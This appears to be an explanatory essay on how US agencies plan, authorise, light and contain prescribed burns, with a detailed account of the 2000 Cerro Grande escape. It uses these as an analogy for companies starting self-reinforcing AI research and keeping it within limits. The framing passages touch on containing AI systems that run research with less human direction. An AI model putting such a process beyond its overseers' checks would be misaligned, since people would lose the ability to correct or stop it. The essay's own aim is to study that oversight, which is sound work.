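# Lessons from escaped prescribed burns for deliberately starting self-reinforcing AI research

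## How a prescribed burn is planned, authorised and lit

A prescribed burn is a fire that people light on purpose under a written plan, usually to clear dead and overgrown vegetation or to restore a habitat. US land agencies, which also call it a prescribed fire, expect it to stay inside a mapped area and behave within limits they set beforehand. A burn has escaped when it leaves that area or exceeds those limits and officials declare it a wildfire. *Interagency Standards for Fire and Fire Aviation Operations* (2026), the National Interagency Fire Center's handbook for federal fire staff, then classifies it as a wildfire, just like a fire started by lightning.

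Prescribed burning is a good source of evidence on what goes wrong when an institution deliberately starts a self-reinforcing process and expects to contain it, because agencies write down in advance how they plan to control each fire and have to review what happened when one escapes.

A process is self-reinforcing when its results bring about more of the same process. Fire needs heat, oxygen and fuel, and a burning pine needle gives off heat that dries the needles beside it and then ignites them, so that they give off heat too. Whether the fire grows, creeps along or dies depends on how much new burning each bit of burning sets off, and that depends far more on the surroundings than on the match. Moisture matters most to how readily a given type of fuel burns, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hazardous Fuels and Wildfire Mitigation* (2025). Grass and other fine fuels dry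 quickly and spread fire fast, while logs take longer to dry and burn for longer.

A fire can also suddenly change how it spreads. Shrubs and low branches, known as ladder fuels, let a fire on the ground climb into the treetops with less heat or wind than it would otherwise need. In high wind it may then spread from crown to crown, faster than it could on the forest floor. Wind can also carry burning twigs and bark beyond the main fire and start new ones, called spot fires. These embers can cross the cleared lines that crews rely on to contain a fire.

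AI research can have a similar structure. Companies use AI systems to write code, run experiments and suggest new training methods, and the results go into the next system, which may be able to do more of this work. Like a burn crew, a company that hands over this research step by step, with less human direction at each step, is starting a process that could feed itself and that it expects to keep within limits. This is only an analogy. People have studied the physics of fire for a long time, and a crew can walk the edges of a forest. Each lesson from prescribed burns therefore needs a separate argument for why it applies to AI research.

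### Why agencies burn

Dead wood, brush and young trees build up where neither people nor fire remove them. Land managers call this vegetation hazardous fuel when its kind, amount and arrangement could feed fires that are hard to control. The two most common ways to reduce it are machinery and fire. A burn consumes some of the fuel and can break up what remains, so the next wildfire has less to spread through. Many plants and animals also evolved with fires of a certain frequency and intensity, and do poorly when fires are too rare or too intense.

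Not burning also has risks. The National Wildfire Coordinating Group (NWCG), through which federal, state, tribal and local agencies agree common standards, tells planners to compare the options and not to assume that doing nothing is the safest. *NWCG Standards for Prescribed Fire Planning and Implementation* (NWCG, 2022) explains that drought, invasive species and the exclusion of fire have left large areas open to severe wildfires. Leaving fuel in place also endangers neighbouring land, because hazardous fuels cross ownership boundaries, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *The Federal Role in Hazardous Wildfire Fuel Treatments* (2026).

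*The Trump administration upended how we fight wildfires* (Colorado Sun, 2026) reported that decades of putting fires out, together with drought, had left Western forests full of dry fuel. *Full suppression* (AP, 2026) described the federal government's new focus on suppressing every new wildfire as a sharp reversal of a decades-long trend towards using fire to manage land. That policy concerns wildfires, and the Forest Service still included prescribed burns in its strategy for 2026.

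The risk of not burning is a reason to burn a given forest at some point in the next few years, but hardly ever a reason to burn it on a particular day, because the fuel that makes the forest dangerous took decades to build up and one more week adds almost nothing. Waiting a week can still mean missing the chance to burn, if suitable weather is rare and the crew has other work. Much of the procedure that follows exists to ensure that the decision to burn on a given day doesn't rest on the general case for burning alone.

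### The plan and the people who sign it

Fire staff call the NWCG standard PMS 484, after its publication number. NWCG still lists the edition of May 2022 as the current one. The Forest Service and four agencies of the Interior Department have to meet it as a minimum and may set stricter rules of their own. (Interior merged its fire programmes into a new US Wildland Fire Service in January 2026.)

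Suppose a Forest Service district wants to burn 300 acres of pine with grass underneath. A gravel road forms the western edge, and crews will scrape a line down to bare soil along the other sides. A group of houses stands two miles to the north-east.

A burn boss, who is qualified to run burns on the ground, prepares the plan or oversees its preparation. The plan has 21 parts in a fixed order, from a signature page to the work after the fire. The preparer describes the fuel inside the burn unit and next to it, and planners have tended to neglect the fuel outside. NWCG names poor unit design and failure to consider conditions outside the unit as common factors in burns that became wildfires. It also advises against copying text from an earlier plan, because the preparer will miss what is different about the new site.

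Someone other than the person who prepared the plan then carries out the technical review. The reviewer must have held a burn boss's qualification for burns at least as difficult as this one. The reviewer marks each part of the plan satisfactory or unsatisfactory, then recommends approval or declines to. The review form is in the plan template, which NWCG (2021) publishes separately as PMS 484-1. The reviewer can be a colleague from the same office. NWCG encourages sending plans elsewhere for a more independent view, and recommends that each unit do so with at least one moderately or highly complex plan a year, but does not require it.

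The agency administrator, the senior official who is accountable for the burn, signs third. In a national forest this is usually the forest supervisor or the district ranger. This signature approves the plan but does not yet allow anyone to light a fire.

All three also sign the complexity rating, a score of the burn's risk and difficulty. The preparer follows a separate NWCG guide to make a preliminary rating early and a final one when the plan is nearly complete. The preparer rates the burn low, moderate or high based on what the fire could damage and how hard it would be to prevent that damage. For the invented burn, the houses raise the rating, though the width of the road might lower it a little.

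The complexity rating determines how experienced the burn boss must be. Only the most highly qualified type may run a high-complexity burn, and the most junior type may run only low-complexity ones. The rating is also the basis for the size of the organisation and the precautions in the plan. Yet NWCG describes it as a "focused, subjective assessment" by experienced burn bosses. If they rate a burn too low, it can end up with a less experienced leader and fewer people, who may have no reason to suspect that anything is missing. A written rationale provides some protection, since the preparer must discuss any high risk that the plan cannot reduce.

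NWCG also recommends a before action review to catch errors at this stage. The team gathers round a map or sand table, assumes that the burn has already failed, and each person explains why. The group should include the most junior crew member and specialists from fields other than fire. Useful answers go into the plan.

### The prescription and the burn window

The prescription is the written set of ranges for weather, fuel moisture and fire behaviour within which the crew may light the burn and keep it going. It has lower limits as well as upper ones because, if the fuel is too damp, the fire goes out or leaves most of the fuel unburned, and the crew has taken a risk for nothing. The planner chooses the ranges to suit the purpose of the burn. If the purpose is to clear grass and brush without killing mature pines, for instance, the flames must be high enough to spread the fire but low enough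 to stay out of the branches.

Below is a small prescription for the invented burn, with forecasts for four days. All the numbers are made up, and a real prescription would also limit wind direction.

| | Prescription | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air temperature (°F) | 45–75 | 48 | 60 | 74 | 79 |
| Relative humidity (%) | 25–50 | 68 | 38 | 26 | 16 |
| Wind speed (mph) | 2–8 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 14 |
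| Moisture of fine dead fuel (%) | 6–11 | 14 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Expected flame length (feet) | 1–4 | under 1 | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Within the prescription? | | No | Yes | No | No |

Monday is too damp, and Thursday is too hot, dry and windy. Wednesday's temperature, humidity, wind and fuel moisture all fall within their ranges, but each is at or near the dangerous end, and together they would produce flames one and a half times as high as the limit. A plan that set only separate ranges, with no limit on their combined effect, would have allowed a burn that day. NWCG warns that a burn at the extremes of every range at once may exceed the fire behaviour the planner wanted, and then counts as out of prescription. It suggests setting out the combinations in a grid so that the burn boss can see which ones are acceptable.

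A burn window is a period in which the forecast stays within the prescription and crews are available. If Tuesday's forecast is within the prescription but the engine crew has gone to a wildfire in the next county, Tuesday is not a burn window.

The forecast for ignition day is not enough, because a fire can last for days. A crew that lights the unit on Tuesday may finish by evening, but logs and stumps can still be smouldering on Thursday, when the wind is 14 miles an hour. NWCG requires a new local forecast on every later day the fire is actively spreading, so that the burn boss can decide how many people to keep there. It also requires the planner to model how fire would behave in the fuel outside the unit, as far as embers might travel. In the invented case, that could mean a field of dry grass beyond the line, where a fire would move much faster than under the pines.

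### The dated authorisation

Even with an approved plan and a likely window for the burn, the district still needs permission to ignite. The agency administrator gives it by signing form 2A, the ignition authorisation, which allows the crew to light this burn between two dates. If nobody has lit the fire by the second date, the permission lapses and the administrator has to issue a new one. NWCG does not intend the administrator to sign the form at the same time as the plan. Months or years may pass between the two signatures, which gives the administrator a reason to reconsider the burn.

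Before signing, the administrator should go through eight points with the burn boss or the fire management officer, who runs the local fire programme. The first is whether anything has changed since the plan was approved. NWCG's examples include drought, insect activity and new housing. Other points cover the preparatory work, the staffing and weather the plan requires, and competition for crews from other fires. The last two are when the administrator wants to be told that the burn boss has called for extra help, and what the administrator expects about declaring a wildfire. Discussing these beforehand means they don't have to be worked out by radio during the burn.

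The form is weaker than it may look, because although the signature and dates are compulsory, the conversation is only recommended and attaching a record of it is optional. The authorisation also lets the crew ignite when the administrator is away. NWCG presents this as useful flexibility, and it is, because a burn window may close before the administrator returns. But the administrator may then have judged conditions some time before the day of the burn. Under the form, the burn boss is expected to report any change in the conditions they discussed and, if necessary, negotiate a new authorisation, which depends on someone noticing the change.

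More senior people take part in decisions about burning during busy fire seasons. US agencies rate the national strain on firefighting crews on a scale of preparedness levels from 1 to 5. According to Fire and Safety Journal Americas' *Tom Schultz outlines 2026 Forest Service fire strategy*, local supervisors and agency leaders are to discuss these decisions from level 3 upwards.

### The go/no-go checklist

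On the morning of the burn, the burn boss completes and signs form 2B, the go/no-go checklist. The burn boss must fill in a new one for each day of active ignition. It opens with two preliminary questions:

- Have conditions in or next to the unit changed in a way that the prescription did not take into account? Drought and the amount of fuel are the examples.
- If so, has someone reviewed the plan, and either obtained approval for an amendment or determined that it needs none?

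If the answer to the first question is "no", the burn boss goes straight to the main list. If it is "yes", the form requires a review of the plan, and the burn boss may go on only after that review has ended in an approved amendment or a finding that the plan needs none. Otherwise, the burn boss must stop.

Amending the plan takes much more work than determining that no amendment is necessary. The agency administrator must approve and sign an amendment before ignition and decide, with written reasons, whether it needs another technical review. The preparer must reassess the complexity rating, and the administrator must revalidate an ignition authorisation that is already signed. Form 2B has no line for who determined that no amendment was necessary, or on what grounds. A burn boss with a crew standing by and a good forecast has an obvious incentive to conclude that the plan can stay as it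 is.

An older version of the first question, which survives in UC ANR's *Prescribed Fire Go/No-Go Checklist*, a form on a University of California site, concerned unusual drought or above-normal fuel in the unit itself. The present version covers any change, in the unit or on neighbouring ground. But it may not cover a drought that had already set in when the preparer wrote the plan and that the preparer overlooked, since that is arguably not a change. The older version also called for a technical review with every amendment. The administrator now decides whether one is needed.

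For long burns, NWCG suggests writing a drought-index threshold into the plan. Its example is the Keetch-Byram index, which runs from 0 to 800. Above 600, a strong front or a shift to gusty wind becomes more likely to turn the burn into a wildfire. A threshold lets the burn boss check for unusual drought by looking up the index, instead of relying on memory and a sense of what is normal. Slow drying over several seasons is hard to notice for someone who works in the same forest every week.

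Nine questions follow, and the burn boss has to be able to answer "yes" to all of them:

1. Does the crew have every permit and clearance?
2. Has it given every required notice, for example to neighbours?
3. Is the preparatory work complete, such as cutting the line?
4. Does the burn boss have the current and projected fire weather forecasts, and are they favourable?
5. Do conditions meet every part of the prescription?
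6. Do they meet every limit on smoke?
7. Are all the planned people and equipment on site and in working order?
8. Has someone checked today that the contingency resources, the extra crews and equipment in the plan, are available?
9. Has everyone had a briefing on the objectives, their own task, the hazards and the ways out?

If any answer on the checklist is "no", the crew may not light even a test fire. The checklist is not scored, so the burn boss cannot offset a missing engine with especially good weather. Agencies may add questions or signatures but may not remove any.

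Nearly all of the nine questions concern whether circumstances on the day match the plan, so hardly any would expose a bad plan. If the prescription allows fuel that is too dry, the burn boss can truthfully answer "yes" to the fifth question and light a dangerous fire. The preliminary question about changed conditions is the main place on the form where anyone has to consider whether the prescription is still right, and it leaves the most to judgement.

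The briefing in the ninth question gives other people a chance to object. At the start of each working period, the burn boss has to brief everyone on the expected weather and fire behaviour, the plans for lighting and holding the fire, and what will happen if it escapes. NWCG advises the burn boss to end by asking what the briefing has missed. It also advises consulting those in charge of ignition and holding before deciding to go, citing change blindness, the tendency to overlook a gradual or unexpected change in a familiar scene.

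### The test fire

If every answer is "yes", the crew lights a test fire, a small fire that shows how the burn is likely to behave. Every plan must provide for one. The crew should light it in a place that represents the unit and where they can easily control it, and the burn boss must record the result. The burn boss then answers the last question on form 2B, which asks whether, in his or her judgement, the crew can carry out the burn according to the plan and the burn will meet the objective.

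The two conditions on the location pull against each other. The easiest place to control a fire is often a damp or shaded corner, or a strip beside the road where the fuel is thin, and such a place says little about the slope where the burn will be hottest. NWCG has collected several ways in which test fires misled burn bosses:

- The crew lit the test in a cooler or moister spot than the rest of the unit, or in fuel that burns differently.
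- They lit it early in the day, and the burn boss underestimated the fire of the afternoon.
- They lit it in a different pattern from the one in the ignition plan, so it did not show how quickly the fire would build up.
- The main ignition was to come from the air, which can set a large area alight almost at once. The heat of the fire may then overpower the wind, and the burning grows intense enough to defeat the holding crew and throw large embers.

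A better site or a later hour can fix the first two problems. The other two are harder to fix because the test is small, and each part of a self-reinforcing process behaves differently when many other parts are active around it. Patches of burning grass heat one another less in a test of a few square yards than in a 50-acre burn. The burn boss can learn from a test fire that the fuel will burn, and roughly how fiercely in today's wind, but not what the full burn will do once its own heat drives it.

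NWCG accepts that the first stretch of the real ignition may often serve as the test fire, and that on a burn of several days the fire already on the ground may serve instead. If there is any doubt about whether the existing fire is representative, NWCG says the burn boss should light a new test fire.

### Ignition, holding and the days afterwards

After a "go" decision, the firing boss directs the people with torches. Crews often start by burning a strip along the inside of the boundary, which they call blacklining, so that the main fire runs out of fuel before it reaches the edge. The firing boss controls the fire partly through the pattern and pace of lighting, and adjusts both as the fire responds.

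The holding crew keeps the fire inside its lines. The plan sets the crew's minimum strength, which the planner must base on how fire would behave outside the boundary, because the crew would have to contain any escape there. The burn boss may not run the burn with fewer people than the plan requires for the current phase. But weather can vary within the prescription, so a crew that is ample in the morning may be barely sufficient when the afternoon is driest. Planners can address this by setting different minimums for the low and high ends of the prescription, which NWCG allows.

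A contingency plan covers events that the holding crew cannot handle. It includes triggers agreed in advance, which NWCG calls management action points. In the invented burn, one might read, "If a spot fire starts beyond the eastern line and grows past a quarter of an acre, call the second engine and stop lighting." The contingency resources may wait somewhere else, but then the plan must state the longest acceptable time for them to arrive. The burn boss must confirm throughout the burn that they remain available. If they drop below the minimum, the crew must secure the fire until replacements are in place.

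Several burns may name the same engine as their reserve, which makes sense as long as only one of them needs it. Once a crew goes to one fire, it no longer counts for the others, and each of their burn bosses has to find a substitute or secure the ignition. But the conditions that push one burn over its line, such as a wind stronger than forecast, tend to affect neighbouring burns in the same hour. NWCG asks local fire managers to judge whether the shared reserves are adequate given the fire danger across the area. It also tells planners to consider two or three things going wrong at once, since almost every major disaster in prescribed burning involved several failures. It observes that most burn bosses expect success, and that many who had to declare a wildfire felt their contingency plans had been inadequate.

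A fire across the line is not automatically an escape. The person whom the plan authorises must declare a wildfire in either of two cases:

- The fire has exceeded the prescription, and the holding and contingency work cannot secure it by the end of the next burning period, the part of the day when fire spreads most actively.
- The fire has left the project area or is likely to, the contingency actions have failed or are likely to fail, and the crew cannot contain it by the end of the next burning period.

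A half-acre spot fire that the crew puts out before dark thus still counts as part of the prescribed burn, and the work may continue. The rule keeps minor incidents from shutting down a programme, but it also means that counts of escapes leave out those that crews caught in time. The people deciding whether to declare a wildfire must also predict whether the crew will succeed while they are working hard to make that happen. The burn boss and the agency administrator may also declare a wildfire for other reasons if they cannot bring events under control.

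After a declaration, an incident commander takes over and the administrator must start a review. The reviewers check whether the plan followed agency policy and whether the burn followed the plan. They also examine the weather and the qualifications of those in charge. NWCG recommends using an independent team of peers.

If nothing crosses the line, the crew goes on to mop-up, putting out whatever still burns near the edge, and then to patrol. Unless the burn boss formally hands over responsibility, he or she keeps it until someone declares the fire out. The National Interagency Fire Center's *2014 Interagency Burn Template* (2014) includes a form on which staff record the date and time of each patrol, which lines they checked, who went, and whether they went by air or on foot. According to NWCG, a significant number of burns become wildfires during this stage. By then most of the crew has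 gone home, and the weather may have moved well outside the prescription under which they lit the fire. NWCG therefore advises deciding beforehand which conditions should bring people back.

### Who can stop a burn

The power to stop a burn changes hands as the work advances.

| Stage | Who can stop it | How |
|---|---|---|
| Technical review | Technical reviewer | Declines to recommend approval |
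| Approval of the plan | Agency administrator | Does not sign |
| Permits | Smoke and burn-permit authorities | Refuse or withhold a permit |
| Ignition authorisation (form 2A) | Agency administrator | Does not sign, or lets the dates run out |
| Checklist (form 2B) | Burn boss | Answers "no" to any of the nine questions, or finds changed conditions and no review |
| After the test fire | Burn boss | Judges that the burn cannot follow the plan or meet its objective |
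| During the burn | Burn boss | Halts the lighting and secures the fire |
| Escape | The person authorised in the plan | Declares a wildfire |

On the day of the burn, one person holds nearly all of this power and is also responsible for getting the burn done. The holding supervisor contributes to the checklist but has no veto under the national standard. Everyone on the crew must raise safety concerns with a supervisor, who may or may not act on them. An agency can require a second signature on form 2B, which seems the simplest way to have someone with less at stake review the decision.

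The table also doesn't show that stopping is harder in the lower rows than in the upper ones. Before the test fire, the crew can pack up and leave, which wastes a day's wages and perhaps a spell of suitable weather. Once the test fire is lit, the burn boss can stop further lighting, but ending the burn takes a crew, water and several hours of tolerable weather. The burn boss is most likely to want to end it when some of these have run short.

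## Cerro Grande, 2000: an underrated burn and late reinforcements

At 7:20 p.m. on 4 May 2000, National Park Service staff lit a test fire near the summit of Cerro Grande, a mountain in northern New Mexico. The fire behaved as expected, so they went ahead with the burn. By 2 a.m. most of the crew had gone down the mountain exhausted, and six people remained to hold the fire. On 7 May a strong wind drove it out of Bandelier National Monument, and on 10 May it burned into the town of Los Alamos. It destroyed 235 structures in and around the town.

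An interagency team had one week to investigate, and finished the National Interagency Fire Center's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Investigation Report* (2000) on 18 May, while crews were still fighting the fire. A Board of Inquiry then spent five months on the same events, interviewed 26 people and contradicted several of the team's findings in the National Park Service's *Cerro Grande Prescribed Fire Board of Inquiry Final Report* (2001). In August 2000, between the two, Hill (2000), in *Fire Management*, told Congress what its auditor, the GAO, had found. (The GAO was then the General Accounting Office and is now the Government Accountability Office.)

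### Why the park burned, and why in May

Wildfires in 1977 and 1996 had threatened Los Alamos and its nuclear weapons laboratory, a few miles east of the mountain. According to NWCG's *Staff Ride to the Cerro Grande Fire*, a guide for firefighters studying the fire on site, the park's managers worried most about upper Frijoles Canyon, where a fire that started in extreme conditions could leave the park and reach the town. They planned to burn about 1,000 acres at the head of the canyon in three phases, beginning with the grass near the summit. They would burn the drier timber within days, then wait weeks or months to burn the damp ground in the middle.

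The date was harder to defend. Hill noted that early May is usually windy in the Southwest and opens the wildfire season, that the area was in a three-year drought, and that four prescribed burns in the region had got out of control in the previous two weeks. Bandelier's staff replied that their site was high and damper than the surrounding country. There had been snow on the ground three weeks earlier, a quarter of an inch of rain had fallen on 30 April, and burning was unrestricted at the region's preparedness level of 3. They were right about the evening of the burn, which was 52°F with a light wind, well inside the prescription.

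The planner rated the consequences of failure as moderate, partly because "no structures are in the immediate area". In the plan's section on smoke, the planner noted that Los Alamos was five miles to the north-east and that the usual daytime wind would carry smoke there, but did not consider whether fire could travel the same way. The National Park Service's Board later found that the staff had studied the unit and its edges thoroughly, but could not tell whether anyone had assessed the risk to the wider landscape.

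### How a web page lowered the complexity rating

The planner rated the burn's complexity on a worksheet of elements such as safety, threats to the boundary, and fuels and fire behaviour. For each element, he picked a value from a guide and multiplied it by a weight. He then added up the results. A total of 40 to 90 counted as low complexity, 91 to 140 as moderate and 141 to 200 as high.

The guide should have listed the values 1, 3 and 5, but the copy on the National Park Service's website listed 1, 2 and 3. Safety, for example, had a weight of 5, and the planner gave it the middle value, so it added 10 points to the total instead of 15. The burn scored 87, which the staff called low to moderate. The first investigators calculated that the correct values would have produced 137, or moderate to high. The Park Service's Board assumed that either a contractor had retyped the numbers wrongly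 or software had renumbered the list while converting it to a web page.

Someone could have caught the mistake from the worksheet alone. The bands run from 40, for a burn with a 1 on every element, to 200, for a burn with a 5 on every element. With 3 as the top value, no burn could score above 120, so nobody who used the web page could have rated any burn as high. All five federal fire agencies had access to the page, and nobody reported the error until the investigation.

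The faulty page explains only part of the underrating. Bandelier's fire management officer and its chief of resources had already raised the burn from low to moderate on their own judgement, and the correct numbers would also have given a moderate rating, with a score of 137, four points short of high. The National Park Service's Board found that the staff had also underrated at least one of three elements (threats to the boundary, fuels and fire behaviour, or the burn's objectives), and that raising any of these on the correct scale would have made the rating high.

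The Board listed the low rating first among five critical causes of the escape because it thought a higher rating would have brought more people, and more skilled ones. But no Park Service policy at the time tied the number of people to the rating, and no policy required a better qualified burn boss for a more complex burn, though NWCG's standard now does. The park could have rated the burn high and sent the same twenty people under the same burn boss. Two people with the top qualification were on the site that night, but neither was in charge. The Board's conclusion therefore depends on a reasonable guess about how the staff would have reacted to a higher rating, and the faulty web page is a less direct cause of the escape than its prominence in the story suggests.

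### The first night

The burn boss, Mike Powell, had also written the plan. On the afternoon of 4 May he told the dispatch centre in Santa Fe, which sent out fire crews for the area, that he planned to burn. The dispatcher was uneasy because the Forest Service had just suspended burning on the neighbouring national forest, wildfires were already burning, and a new fire in the park would give the public mixed messages. But the dispatcher could not stop the burn, since the park had to notify its neighbours but did not need their agreement. Hill testified that nobody had told Bandelier's officials about the suspension before they lit the fire, which is hard to reconcile with the Board's record of this call.

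The crew was already tired when the burn began. According to NWCG, the twenty people, half park staff and half a hand crew from the Northern Pueblo Agency, had worked a normal day and then hiked about two and a half hours to the summit. After the test fire, they began burning a black strip downhill through the grass along the north-eastern edge, putting out both sides as they went with backpack pumps and spruce branches.

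The National Park Service's Board identified three decisions over the next few hours as irreversible. Powell made the first at about 9 pm. Progress was slow and extinguishing the inner side of the strip was taking a lot of water and effort, so he told the crew to stop and let the fire creep down into the unit. Until then, the crew could have stopped work at any time and left only a strip of burned grass with cold edges. John Robertson, a fire behaviour analyst for the National Interagency Fire Center, concluded that after this decision they could no longer stop the fire from spreading downhill into the timber. They were now committed to managing it for as long as it burned.

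Powell had reasons for his choice. The burn was meant to consume that grass anyway, and he assumed that the fire would go out by itself lower down. The timber was damp enough that the crew twice failed to light it on the western side. But the fire needed more attention almost at once. At about 10 pm Powell walked back up to the test area and found that the fire had burned through the black strip and was moving south-west, towards the privately owned Baca Ranch, faster than he had expected.

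The original plan had allowed the crew to burn 32 acres of the ranch and tolerate up to 20 acres of stray fire there. The owner had since pulled out, and that same day the superintendent had approved an amendment to keep the fire off the ranch altogether. The crew therefore had to burn a second strip down the western side, which took from 11:15 pm until 2:30 am. The Board found that the amendment did not affect the outcome, because the fire never escaped onto the ranch. That conclusion seems hasty, because keeping fire off the ranch occupied a tired crew for more than three hours and might have taken less work under the original agreement.

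Around midnight, Powell decided that the hand crew was too tired to hold the fire overnight and sent it off to rest. When he learned that the crew had not come prepared to stay the night, he released it altogether. The park staff, who were supposed to be the next day's holding crew, took over the night watch, so nobody was left to relieve them in the morning. Powell could still find replacements, but he no longer had any rested people of his own to use if he couldn't.

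At 3:17 am, having hiked down and driven to the office, he telephoned the dispatch centre. The two sides never agreed on what he said:

- Powell said that he tried to order a 20-person crew to be on the site by morning, and that the dispatcher told him to call back later.
- The dispatcher said that Powell reported on the fire and mentioned that he intended to order a crew and a helicopter in the morning.

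On either account, the call ended without a confirmed order, and Powell went to bed. The Board faulted him for conveying no urgency and for not waking the park's fire management officer or the dispatch centre manager. According to the plan, two crews and a helicopter should have been available within four hours, so an order at 3:17 could have put them on the mountain soon after seven. Only Powell knew that nobody was coming, and the people holding the fire assumed that their relief would be there in the morning.

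### Eight hours without relief

At 6 am Paul Gleason, a fire specialist from the Park Service's regional office who had come as an observer, woke Powell and urged him to get the crews moving. By then the fire had crept below the end of the black strip. Powell said he called dispatch at 6:30 and nobody answered. The dispatchers said they were on duty and the telephone did not ring.

When the two sides did speak, at about 7:30, they found that they defined contingency resources differently. Park staff believed that once they had confirmed before ignition that the crews in their plan were available, they could call on them whenever they needed to. Hill reported that the Forest Service dispatcher and regional officials read the rules as making such crews available only after a prescribed burn had become a wildfire. Under that reading, the crews could not help prevent an escape.

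The Park Service could have ended the argument by declaring a wildfire, but did not want to. The dispatcher and the park's fire management officer agreed to get round the rule by ordering crews for a wildfire already burning on the national forest and diverting them to Cerro Grande. The helicopter arrived at 10:30 and a hotshot crew, one of the most highly trained kind, at about 11. The crew then had to climb the mountain, and seems to have reached the trouble spot at about 12:30.

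The trouble had begun at around 10 or 10:30, when the holding crew saw a slopover (fire that had crossed the line) on the upper eastern side. The park staff had been on duty since 7 am the day before, and some eventually worked for 30 to 35 hours without relief. Powell needed sleep, so he handed over to Gleason at about 10. Nearly everyone went to fight the slopover, which left the lower edge of the burn unattended. That afternoon, fire moved down into the timber planned for the second phase.

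A mistaken belief about funding then affected the decision to declare a wildfire. Park staff thought the burn's budget would cover only one crew, one helicopter and one load of fire retardant. Robertson found that prescribed burns had no such funding limit, and called the misunderstanding critical. Shortly before 1 pm the firefighters asked for aircraft to drop retardant, and Gleason declared a wildfire. With more crews and aircraft, they contained the slopover after it had burned 20 to 30 acres.

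### Fires lit to stop the fire

Gleason, now the incident commander, had two main options. Crews could build a line straight across the bottom of the fire, but this required more people than he had, and they would be working among dead trees that might fall on them. Or they could fall back to prepared lines on either side and to State Road 4 below, and burn off the fuel in between before the fire arrived. He and the park's managers chose to fall back. Burning out is a standard technique, but here it meant lighting much more fire, over several shifts, to surround a few hundred acres.

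The crews gave most of their attention to the eastern side, because the prevailing wind blew towards it and the town lay beyond. On the evening of 6 May they also burned out along the western side, down towards the road. On the mountainside, slope affected the fire more than wind did, and the fire backed slowly downhill. Near the road the ground is flat, so the west wind could push the fire across the whole width of the unit, which was full of unburned timber.

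By mid-morning on 7 May, trees were catching fire in the south-western corner. The crews stopped burning along the road at 10 am because of the wind. But sometime between 10 and 11:30 (accounts differ), a helicopter dropped more fire on the western side to widen the line. At 11:50, embers started a spot fire across the road in Frijoles Canyon. People on the ground estimated gusts of up to 50 miles an hour. The fire climbed into the tree crowns and ran east, out of the park. Robertson thought the burning near the road had contributed by supplying the flames and by heating and drying the canopy above them.

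Hill went further and concluded that the fire introduced on the western side "led directly" to the loss of control. The official in charge later acknowledged that introducing it was a tactical error and said he would not have done so with better information about the wind. The first investigators wrote that the crews had departed from their own suppression plan. The National Park Service's Board disagreed, but its findings on the tactics were mixed. It held that the timing and location of the western burning had contributed to the escape, but elsewhere that Gleason had given sound direction on both.

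The Board was also inconsistent about the weather. It listed extreme winds that nobody had predicted among the causes, but its own findings include a red flag warning (an official alert for dangerous fire weather) for high westerly winds on both 6 and 7 May. The outlook given on 5 May did not include a wind forecast for the 7th, because the Albuquerque weather office considered such forecasts unreliable that far ahead. Still, a meteorologist at the Los Alamos laboratory had found that three-day spells of strong wind and high fire danger occurred about once every four years in spring and early summer. A windy day was an ordinary hazard once the fire had become several days' work in May.

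From then on the fire grew much faster than firefighters could control it. The figures below come from Hill's slides, and the area is the total burned to date.

| | Firefighters | Acres burned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 May, 8 pm | 19 | – |
| 5 May, 2 am | 6 | – |
| 5 May, 1 pm | 28 | – |
| 7 May | 100 | 550 |
| 8 May | about 330 | 3,040 |
| 9 May | about 500 | 3,700 |
| 10 May | about 500 | 10,000 |
| 11 May | about 570 | 19,000 |
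| 12–19 May | over 1,000 | almost 48,000 |

One rested crew might have been enough to control the burn on the first morning. The fire's final size is uncertain, but the 100 Fires Project's *Cerro Grande Fire* (2023) puts it at 43,000 acres. More than 18,000 people had to leave their homes, and Hill estimated the damage at about $1 billion.

### Where the investigators disagreed

Investigators disagreed about whether one crew would have been enough. The first team found that the crews' late arrival made an isolated spot fire harder to control but did not affect the escape. The Board concluded instead that the crews came too late to contain the slopover, which forced the declaration of a wildfire and led to the burning out that caused the escape. An appendix to the first team's report partly supports the Board. In it, Robertson judged that enough people on the site that morning would probably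 have held the slopover, in which case nobody would have needed to light fires along the road.

In another appendix to the National Interagency Fire Center's report, Dan O'Brien, also a fire behaviour analyst, estimated that a crew would have to clear 28 chains of line an hour (a chain is 66 feet) to contain a five-acre spot fire in the weather forecast for the afternoon of 5 May. The two people who had watched the eastern side overnight could not have managed that. The hotshot crew could clear 40 chains an hour, and the twenty or so people present on the first night could together clear 38. If the estimate is right, the original crew was large enough, and the burn failed because nobody replaced it when it wore out. The calculation assumes a single small fire and people fit to work, so it supports this explanation but does not settle the matter.

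The two inquiries also disagreed about the plan's 13-question go/no-go checklist. The first investigators found that nobody had completed it. The Board replied that Powell and his colleagues had discussed every item at the briefing, and that Park Service policy did not require them to write anything down. (Today's burn boss has to sign the form.) Both statements can be true, but the ninth question makes the lack of a written record look more serious than the Board allowed. The question was whether resources, including backup, were adequate to contain an escape in the worst case, and whether a standing order with the dispatch centre was complete. Powell said that he had confirmed the crews were available, but the first investigators found that nobody had ordered them or placed them on standby. It is easy to confuse the two in conversation. Someone who had to write "yes" beside a question about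 a standing order might have telephoned the dispatch centre to place one, and discovered the disagreement about contingency resources before there was any fire.

The first team wrote that federal personnel had "failed to properly plan and implement" the burn. Interior Secretary Bruce Babbitt spoke of a systematic failure and compared the mistakes to pebbles that start a landslide (High Country News, 2000). He ruled out criminal charges (News On 6, 2000). Within days, an independent review board endorsed the team's findings, except those about the weather service. The later Board found that the staff had made errors of judgement but had broken no policy, and that the policies as a whole were "seriously inadequate". It recommended retraining for three of the five employees under review and no action against the other two. CBS News (2001) summarised this as blaming the agency's policies instead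 of its staff.

Much of the disagreement came from the different standards each side applied. The first team judged the staff partly by a 1995 federal fire policy that the agencies had endorsed but never fully written into their manuals, while the Board judged them by the manuals in force on 4 May. Staff could meet the Board's standard by following every rule and still lose the fire, which suggests the rules were inadequate. The Board had more time and better evidence, but it was less independent, since five of its six members worked for the Park Service and the employees under review had chosen two representatives who took part in its deliberations. Even so, it severely criticized Powell for not securing replacements that night, not telling anyone that he had failed to get them, and not adding people when the fire didn't go out as he had assumed it would.

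### The gaps in policy

Hill said the GAO had not come to assign blame, and most of his findings concern gaps in the rules. Everyone who reviewed the plan worked at Bandelier, and the superintendent who approved it acknowledged that he was not technically competent to analyse it. The GAO recommended that qualified people from outside the agency review the plans for risky burns. It also recommended that the agencies define contingency resources, including who could call them, when, and how fast they had to arrive. Finally, it wanted the agencies to require a documented and reviewed go/no-go decision for every burn.

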